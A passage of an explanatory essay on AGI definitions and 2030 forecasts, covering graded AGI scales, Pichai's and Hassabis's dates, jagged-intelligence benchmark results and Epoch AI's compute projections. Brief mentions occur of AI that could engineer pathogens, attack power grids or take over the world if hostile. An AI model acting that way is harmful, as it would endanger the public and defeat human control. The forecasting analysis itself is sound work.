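# Forecasts for 2030: will dramatic AI progress arrive before artificial general intelligence?

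## What the forecasts are about: general intelligence, milestones and effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental work. AI companies, researchers and forecasting groups have published many dates for its arrival, a good number of them around 2030. For anyone planning for that year, it matters at least as much whether AI can change the world dramatically by then without AGI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that AI would narrowly miss AGI by 2030 but that the world would be dealing with dramatic progress anyway. Whether he is right depends on definitions as well as evidence, because forecasters mean different things by "AGI" and "dramatic".

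### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001. Its usual modern meaning is looser. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines AGI as matching or exceeding human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and adds that definitions vary. They differ on how many abilities a system needs, how well it must perform, and whether it must have been deployed.

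The best-known graded scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a table that rates systems by breadth and performance. A system is either narrow, with a clearly scoped task, or general, with a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Its performance is compared with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares it only with people fluent in English. An "emerging" system equals or somewhat beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. In 2023, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman, but narrow. ChatGPT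 was general but only emerging, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but below that level on most other tasks.

Older definitions fall at different points on this scale. Legg's description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits the competent level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which fits the virtuoso level better. Two people can therefore name the same year for "AGI" when one expects a system that matches a middling professional and the other expects one that matches the best in a hundred.

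The weaker half of the scale is its measure of breadth, which classes a system only as general or not. Morris and colleagues declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, but guessed that it would be very high and probably not 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this either-or classification and proposed five levels of generality instead.

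*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage and speed. They base these on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a division of intelligence into broad abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

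GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. It scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for very strong performance on some tasks combined with failures on tasks people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. The total also depends heavily on how the scores are combined. A plain average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because its memory score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by treating general intelligence as adequacy in every domain at once and comparing models under a range of averaging rules.

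Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind when they did the work, propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people a system outperforms, instead of combining the results into a single total. They would compare systems with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults. The choice of group matters because the median adult with a secondary education is easier to outperform at accounting than the median trained accountant.

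*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in the journal *Nature*, sets the bar for AGI low enough that current systems already meet it. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four scholars work, they reason that no individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so it is unfair to require that of a machine. They also argue that leading models converse well, reach gold-medal level at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on less evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated-adult test and finds that the systems of 2025 fail it, because the test requires parity across the full range of abilities and the systems' abilities are uneven.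 These conclusions are compatible because Chen and colleagues require flexible competence, while the test requires that there be no serious gaps.

Morris and colleagues hold as a principle that a system with the potential to replace workers counts as AGI even if nobody has deployed it, because law, ethics or public resistance may keep it out of use regardless of its abilities. Definitions based on money blur this distinction between ability and deployment. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. If a system becomes AGI only once it has displaced a large part of human labour, then AGI cannot, by definition, arrive before its effects. Whether it will do so should be an open question for forecasters.

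### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), started from the effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

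- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

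AI does not have to be general to be transformative. Karnofsky thought that anything worthy of the name AGI would probably be transformative, but that AI could also be transformative by outperforming people in a small number of domains. His examples include systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science as a whole, even if they lack other abilities. The standard definition of transformative AI mixes capability with effect. Karnofsky's test about jobs concerns what systems *can* do, and he acknowledged that neither of his two versions of the definition strictly implies the other.

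The bar for "transformative AI" is also higher than it sounds. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which might permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent but would still fall far short of an industrial revolution. The paper therefore distinguishes levels of transformation. A forecast of "dramatic" change by 2030 may refer to any of these levels, and the lower ones are much easier to predict.

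### Milestones, effects and their order

A capability milestone is a specified thing an AI system can do, such as replacing a company's programmers. A societal impact is a change that AI causes in the world, in jobs, output, science or security. A product's capability can differ from its impact. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it drew better than most people can, but thought it might be only competent in practice because ordinary users struggled to write the instructions that brought out its best work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation or economic spread. To predict economic effects, Burnell and colleagues suggest testing a system on the actual work from start to finish, with their cognitive tests as a complement.

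In *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises people to stop relying on the term. She says anyone who expects a sharp change in the world should name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as full automation of AI research, and explain why. Forecasters follow this good advice unevenly.

Once milestone and impact are separate, they can come in three orders.

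**Impact before AGI.** Karnofsky's definition explicitly allows for AI to have a major impact before AGI arrives, and Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for this. They write that some strategically important kinds of AI could come before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. A system with no long-term memory might do either. Jaggedness counts against a system in a test of generality, but it doesn't prevent a major impact as long as the system is strong in the abilities that matter.

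AGI and its dramatic effects could arrive together. Morris and colleagues wrote that competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". The reasoning is that many jobs and research projects are bundles of tasks, and a system that fails at one of them still needs a person. Once AI can do the remaining tasks, it could replace people in many occupations at about the same time.

AGI could arrive well before its main effects. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, because industries need many complementary innovations before they can use what a system can do. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, gives a different reason for the delay in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin. He suggests that even a new superintelligent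 system might resemble a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs, because it would lack experience of the firm, working relationships and the trust of colleagues, some of which takes calendar time to acquire. He estimates that it would need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, before it could do senior work.

### How to read a median

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will come, and forecasters usually state it as a median. For one person, the median is the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and for a group it is the middle answer. People often misread the median as the most likely year, or as a deadline that proves the forecast wrong if missed.

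Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) uses an example in which a forecast's most likely year differs from its median. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median is later than the most likely year because the event cannot happen earlier than today but could happen much later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median.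 With a distribution of this shape, that comparison makes a forecast appear to move later even when the forecaster has not changed her mind.

A group's median also hides how much its members disagree. Three forecasters who answer 2037, 2038 and 2039 have the same median as three who answer 2029, 2038 and 2075.

A forecaster whose median is after 2030 may still think there is a substantial chance of arrival by then. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he sees about a one in five chance of it within five years. A forecast for 2030 therefore needs the probability by that year, which a median alone does not give. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were hostile and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress, so his 2038 and Kokotajlo's 2030 are dates for different events.

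### Putting the pieces together

Let A stand for the arrival of AGI by 2030 and D for dramatic impact by 2030. Dramatic impact either happens in a world with AGI or in a world without it, so its total probability is the sum of the two routes:

P(D) = P(A) · P(D|A) + (1 − P(A)) · P(D|not A)

P(D|A) is the chance of dramatic impact if AGI has arrived, and P(D|not A) is the chance if it has not. The table shows what happens when a forecaster lowers her probability of AGI from 0.4 to 0.2. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

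| P(D\|A) | P(D\|not A) | P(D) when P(A) = 0.4 | P(D) when P(A) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

In the top row, where AI can do a great deal short of AGI, halving P(A) lowers P(D) by only five percentage points. In the middle row, where dramatic change mostly waits for AGI, it lowers P(D) by 15. The bottom row assumes long lags, so even AGI by 2030 would not have changed much by then, and its date again matters little. In general, a change in P(A) moves P(D) by that change times the difference between the two conditional probabilities. If P(A) stays at 0.2 and P(D|A) at 0.95, raising P(D|not A) from 0.2 to 0.7 raises P(D) from 0.35 to 0.75, far more than any change in P(A) does in the table. The dispute over Pichai's claim is therefore largely about P(D|not A), though most of the published argument is about P(A).

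In this formula, redefining AGI should not change P(D), because the definition of D does not mention AGI. By Chen and colleagues' low bar, AGI has already arrived, so P(A) is 1 and P(D) equals P(D|A). This does not make dramatic change more likely, because P(D|A) now has to cover every future that could follow from existing models, including those in which little changes.

The top row has a weakness, because it keeps P(D|not A) at 0.7 even when P(A) falls, though P(D|not A) is an average over very different worlds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the worlds without AGI narrowly miss it and have a 0.9 chance of dramatic impact, while in the other half progress stalls early and the chance is 0.5. The average is 0.7. But a forecaster who cuts P(A) to 0.2 may well do so because of news of a slowdown, which also makes early stalls more common among the worlds without AGI. If stalls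 make up three quarters of those worlds, P(D|not A) drops to 0.6 and P(D) to 0.67, compared with 0.75 in the table. Pichai spoke of a narrow miss, which is the more favourable case, and a forecaster can agree with him about that case but doubt that it is what will happen if AGI doesn't arrive.

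## Google's leaders on progress by 2030 and the date of AGI

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), Fridman loosely described AGI as the level of a human expert in many of the main fields of work and asked Pichai whether it was possible by 2030. Pichai thought AI would get there slightly after that date, but said the term hardly mattered. He felt strongly that progress would be dramatic and that people would be dealing with its consequences, good and bad, "in a big way by 2030". His forecast covers both what AI can do and how it affects people, and evidence of greater capability is only indirect evidence of those effects.

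Pichai based his date for AGI mostly on earlier predictions. In 2010 DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, talked of reaching AGI in 20 years. In 2012 Google Brain, Google's own research team, showed that a neural network could recognise a picture of a cat, and Pichai recalled that people at Google then also talked of a couple of decades. Those predictions give a date between 2030 and the early 2030s, which is consistent with his "slightly after" 2030. He was standing by old guesses that still looked reasonable in 2025, rather than calculating a date from how fast AI was improving.

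He called current AI far from general because its abilities were uneven. He used the phrase "artificial jagged intelligence", which he thought might come from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for systems that make dramatic progress but still get numbers wrong or miscount the r's in "strawberry".

### What Pichai's evidence can show

The facts that bear on Pichai's view of 2030 are spread across the conversation rather than set out as a single case, and he gave several of them in answer to other questions.

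By one figure, Google's models were handling 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Pichai took the fiftyfold rise as a sign that human curiosity has no limit, but it could have several causes. Total tokens equal the number of users, times requests per user, times tokens per request, so if each of those grows 3.7 times, the total grows about fifty times. Tokens per request can also rise without the user getting anything more, because many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon on simple questions at two effort settings. The model used 9,852 reasoning tokens per answer at the higher setting and 787 at the lower one, but was no more reliable at the higher setting. The growth in tokens shows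 that Google could serve AI on an enormous scale and that people or software were using it, but not whether anyone's work or life changed.

Asked whether progress would hit a wall, Pichai said Google's researchers saw "significant headroom". They were still finding improvements in the initial training on huge amounts of data, in the tuning that follows it, in letting models reason for longer and in teaching them to use tools. As an example, he said the video generator Veo 3 had a dramatically better grasp of physics than the original Veo. These researchers knew more than outsiders about what was coming, but they also had reasons to be optimistic about their own work. Pichai's confidence also covered a shorter period than his forecast. He said that each year he considers whether ten times more computing power will bring progress, and that he expected a lot of progress in the year ahead. That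 expectation held up, since by November 2026 researchers had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but one year is less than a quarter of the time from June 2025 to the end of 2029.

He named computing power as the main limit, meaning the computing power needed to run models. Google was releasing its mid-sized Pro models but not the largest size, Ultra, because Ultra would be much slower and more expensive to run. Pro had 80% to 90% of Ultra's capability, and each new Pro matched the previous generation's Ultra, so the models most people used were perhaps a few months behind the best Google could build. This suggests that the cost of running models will not by itself keep a new capability from the public for years. Whether computing power can keep growing until 2030 depends on chips, electricity and money.

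The interview gives only one measure of AI's effect on a company's work, and it concerns Google's own engineers. About 30% of Google's code involved AI suggestions, but the company estimated that its "engineering velocity" had risen by only 10%. This corresponds to a labour uplift, the number of times faster people work with AI than without it, of 1.1, so work that used to take 100 days would take about 91. The many published figures for the share of code that AI writes can therefore overstate the gain in speed, since engineers do much besides writing code. Pichai fairly called 10% a massive number for a company with tens of thousands of engineers, but it is not dramatic in the sense of his forecast. Google planned to hire more engineers the following year. Pichai expected a bigger gain once AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, became more robust.

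Pichai said he saw "glimpses" of AGI while riding through a San Francisco crowd in a robotaxi from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had by then given 10 million paid rides. Its cars do only one job, so they are a better example of his other point, that AI can affect daily life without being general. They also show how long this can take. Fridman had first seen a Google self-driving car more than a decade earlier, and Pichai said of the project that the final 20% takes 80% of the time. By that rule, a team that gets 80% of the way in three years needs another 12 to finish. Some of the AI products that looked nearly ready in 2025 could still be unfinished in 2030.

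Pichai's broadest argument, which does not depend on any of these figures, is that AI will matter more than fire or electricity. He has said this since about 2017, and he told Fridman the reason is that AI is the first technology that can speed up the making of new things, including better AI. If he is right, the effects could eventually be enormous, but that is no reason to expect them by 2030 in particular.

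### How much change would be dramatic?

Pichai didn't define "dramatic" or "a big way", so nobody can score his forecast without choosing a threshold. The only consequence he described in any detail was that society would need a way to disclose which videos AI had made. Veo 3 could already produce such videos when he said this, so his forecast was already close to true if that problem is enough to satisfy it. A 10% gain in engineering speed is only a small part of the change required if the threshold is Karnofsky's transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

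Pichai's vagueness is partly excusable because, as he remarked, the value of a technology is hard to capture. He recalled a study that he thought had put the worth of Google Search at a few thousand dollars per person per year, and asked how anyone would measure the value of AlphaFold. Large benefits may well not appear in the usual statistics, but a forecaster who relies on that can never be shown to be wrong. Even a crude target, such as doubling Google's engineering velocity by 2030, would have made his claim more useful. He is similarly vague about other technologies. In a later Google podcast, *Get an in-depth look at Gemini 3 with CEO Sundar Pichai*, he predicted "breathless excitement" about quantum computing in about five years.

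### Jagged intelligence at the end of 2026

What an AI just short of AGI can do depends on which abilities it lacks. Kelly and colleagues trace the idea that AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", to a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, who studied knowledge workers using AI in 2023 and called the boundary of what it could do a "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" the following year. Jaggedness matters to forecasters because an AI's success at a hard task is poor evidence that it can do an easy one. That inference works well for people. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always count the mugs in a photograph, so employers do not check.

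Humanity's First Exam attempts to measure how AI models perform on tasks that are easy for people. Researchers at Google, who created it, first collected widely shared social-media posts of advanced models failing at elementary tasks. They then wrote new questions of the same kinds: counting objects, reading text in a picture, following where an arrow points, reordering a list, and noticing that a familiar riddle has changed. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense, and failing it had to look absurd. At least one of five current models also had to get it wrong in four attempts. The researchers wrote close variants of each question, such as the same puzzle with different names or a different layout, and four people tried each original. They dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved, and others with ambiguities or wrong answers. This left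 136 families of four questions, or 544 in total.

They ran every question six times on each of 18 models. The ordinary score is the share of tries that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/15, where C(*c*,4) is the number of ways to pick four from *c*. This is 1 for six correct, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that gets 23 of the family's 24 tries right therefore scores 96% on the ordinary measure and 33% on the strict one.

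The table gives the five best models by the strict score and three others, all at their highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
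| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models average about 86% on the strict score. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve at least one question in practically every family, but that they are inconsistent. This seems too generous to the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so its results vary little between tries. It fails about 2% of the questions every time. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time, but it scores 92% because its failures are concentrated in a few places. Those failures look like real gaps in ability, even where the model can answer closely related questions.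 Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half to variation between tries.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helps much less with vision than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 97.5%, but on vision questions only from 67% to 70%. The models' scores ranged from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision, whereas the human testers were most accurate on vision questions and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning.

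People who tried the original questions without calculators or other tools got 90.8% of those in the final set right, less than the best models, so 86% should not be read as a failing grade next to a human 100%. They had one try each and did not see the variants, so there is no human score on the strict measure. A person who made random mistakes on 9.2% of tries would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five, though real mistakes are probably not random. The researchers also chose questions that models had got wrong in the spring and summer of 2026, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for everyday requests. The gaps are shrinking quickly. The strict score rose by nine percentage points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by 24 between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

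Pichai's description of AI as jagged thus still held 17 months later, although it had become harder to find text questions of the "strawberry" sort that defeated the best models. Whether jagged systems have the large effects he forecast depends on the kind of work. They can do a great deal in mathematics or in a search for new drug candidates, where one success in many tries is enough, provided that somebody can check the result easily. A company that wants to process invoices or drive a car without supervision needs the system to be right every time, so a 2% gap in its abilities may keep a person in the job. An AI that fell just short of AGI might therefore transform some sciences but change much office work less than its average scores would suggest.

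### Hassabis's stricter bar

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whom Kelly and colleagues thank as a sponsor of the exam, would not count a system with such gaps as AGI. His definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

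The test is about invention. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be working from a precise statement that dates from 1859, but the equations of general relativity did not exist in 1911, so the machine would have to come up with them itself. The cut-off is well chosen because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which gives the machine roughly the same starting point he had.

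Hassabis's test still has problems as a test for AGI. The surviving writing from before 1911 is a small fraction of what modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little data. Passing would not show that the system could do simple tasks such as counting mugs. Almost every person would fail, including most physicists. Hassabis is asking for performance near the very top of the *Levels of AGI* scale in at least one field, as well as breadth.

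### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI should make his forecast later than Pichai's, but he now expects AGI sooner than Pichai did. Their definitions therefore cannot explain the difference, though some of it may be because they spoke at different times.

Hassabis usually forecasts AGI in years from the day he is speaking, so his forecasts are easier to compare as calendar dates. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", which means 2033 at the latest. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of it within five years, or by the spring of 2031, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) in the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). In May he still expected it around 2030 but told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that 2029 was possible. Soon afterwards, at Stanford University, he said "2030 plus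 or minus a year", as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. In a *Wall Street Journal* profile in October 2026, he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and gave two to three years, or October 2028 to October 2029.

Hassabis's estimates have shifted less steadily than this sequence suggests. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an undated summary of another interview, puts his estimate for AGI at five to ten years. Kanchwala notes that other outlets report he gave longer ranges at Davos and at a summit in India in February 2026, and says the exact trajectory is disputed.

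The Paper quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI was "three to five years" away in June 2026 and "two to three" in October. The midpoint of his range fell by 18 months, from four years to two and a half, but four of those months had passed between the two statements. His central date therefore became 14 months earlier, moving from about June 2030 to April 2029. The late end of the range moved 20 months earlier, and the early end moved eight.

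Hassabis's range of "two to three years" spans only one year, though nobody has built AGI, whereas Kokotajlo's 80% interval stretched past 2050. Hassabis attached no probability to his range, so it might be the one he thinks most likely or one he is nearly sure of, and those possibilities would call for very different preparations.

Over a longer period, Hassabis's dates have been rather stable. In 2010, DeepMind estimated that AGI would take 20 years, and in the middle of 2026 he was still naming 2030. McDowell (2026), in an account of the Stanford conversation, quotes him as saying that the "broad arcs" of the original plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, had gone "unbelievably well". If AGI does arrive around 2030, the founders will have made an unusually good long-range technology forecast. So far, we can say only that they have not had to abandon it after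 16 years of progress.

### What changed his mind

The reasons Hassabis gave in the spring were mainly about agents. He told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and that he could see agents working now and imagine them a year on. Business Chief reports that at Stanford he called 2026 a turning point because agents and tool use had become helpful in people's work. He also spoke of "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making the engineers who build AI much more productive, although the systems were not yet improving on their own. This could bring AGI forward by speeding up research. He gave no figure for the productivity gain to compare with Google's 10% figure from a year earlier.

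The Paper suggests that another basis for the October date is Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins bind to drug-like molecules, and in May it raised $2.1 billion. The link to his AGI forecast is the outlet's own interpretation, and it is weak because predicting how molecules bind is a narrow skill. A system can be superhuman at it, as AlphaFold was at its own task, without being any closer to general intelligence. Isomorphic is more relevant to the question of AI's effects, but it had not yet applied for its first clinical trial, which it planned to do by the end of 2026.

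In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training ends, "has not been cracked yet". Neither agents nor drug discovery solves that problem. Kantrowitz also lists the need for better memory and more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once, and in April Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck. People learn continually without trying, so by his definition a system that cannot is not AGI, however useful it is. His October date therefore requires researchers to solve continual learning by 2029 at the latest. They may, particularly if coding agents are speeding up their work. Useful agents are evidence of that speed-up, but only indirect evidence that researchers will solve the problem.

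At Google's developer conference in May, Hassabis said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a point after which AI changes the world too fast for people to foresee. He told Axios that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare with more urgency. He was talking about his wording rather than his dates, but he also has reason to favour an early date in public, because he wants people to hurry and his company sells AI.

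### Agents as a rehearsal

Hassabis and Pichai largely agree about AI's effects before AGI. Hassabis told Axios that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run", a test of how society copes before far more powerful systems arrive. His example was Anthropic's model Mythos, which had caught businesses and governments unprepared. He called it a warning shot and used it to argue for faster work on safety.

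Hassabis still expects the biggest change to come from AGI itself. The Paper reported that he told a Stanford audience AGI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution and unfold ten times as fast, fitting a century of change into a decade. Pichai said that dramatic consequences would come whether or not AI qualified as AGI. Hassabis gives reasons to think that P(D|not A) in the earlier formula is well above zero, but most of the probability of change on the scale he has in mind depends on AGI arriving.

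He has put a date on one consequence of AI that could come before AGI. According to a report cited by Kanchwala, he warned at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that a serious security incident would occur within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. That warning is narrower than anything in Pichai's forecast, and by the end of 2028 it should be possible to say whether the incident happened.

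## Epoch AI's projections to 2030 and the argument from computing power

Pichai and Hassabis based their dates on old guesses and on what they saw inside Google. Other forecasters arrive at 2030 by estimating how long AI companies can keep increasing the computing power, or "compute", they use to train their systems. AI has improved largely because companies have used more compute every year. Continuing that growth until about 2030 would require amounts of electricity, chips and money that may be impossible to supply. Some forecasters therefore conclude that either AGI will arrive by then or progress will slow.

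### How large a training run could become

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetical operations it takes. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. In August 2024, Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on the growth of AI, published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examines whether the largest runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considers four possible limits. Its unit for chips is the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

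| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a supply but a speed limit | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

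Latency limits training because training proceeds in steps, and each step can't start until the previous one finishes. Larger models need more steps. A developer can put more data into each step, but beyond a certain amount this helps little, so a large enough model can't be trained in a few months, however many chips the developer owns.

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be technically possible by the end of the decade, and that power would run short before chips did. It did not settle whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The conclusion was also far from certain, because a supply of power, chips or data at the bottom of Epoch's range would make the run impossible.

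The projected run is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. At fourfold annual growth, the number of years *n* satisfies 4ⁿ = 10,000, so *n* = log 10,000 / log 4, or about 6.6. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a run of that size would arrive at the end of 2029. With fivefold growth the date would be the end of 2028, and with threefold growth the summer of 2031.

Epoch bases its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a less precise number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

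Epoch expected the capacity of US data centres to grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. The best-equipped company might be able to devote 26% of the remaining 30 GW, or about 8 GW, to one run. That is enough, but the 30 GW is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If capacity grew by 12% a year instead, to 79 GW, the same company would have only about 5 GW for the run.

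### A forecast that does not need AGI

In September 2025, Epoch AI published a broader study, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It is the most detailed case for large changes by 2030 that does not assume AGI. Epoch states that the views are its authors' own. Google has an interest in hearing that heavy spending on AI will pay off, but most of the study's trends come from data that outsiders can check.

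Epoch extends current trends unless there is a clear reason to expect a break. It does this first for compute, investment, data, chips and power, and then for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. It judges what a solved benchmark would mean for real work by looking at how people already use AI and what experts in each field expect. The method works only where scores have already begun to rise, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. Epoch declined to give a date for AGI because some of the abilities AGI needs had no good benchmark, and AI had made no measurable progress on others.

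On these trends, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, half of what Epoch had called feasible a year earlier. The computing cluster would cost about $200 billion and draw about 10 GW, more than all but the largest power stations produce. Epoch thought that much power might be too hard to arrange at one site, but companies were already spreading training over several.

Its projections for science and engineering cover four fields:

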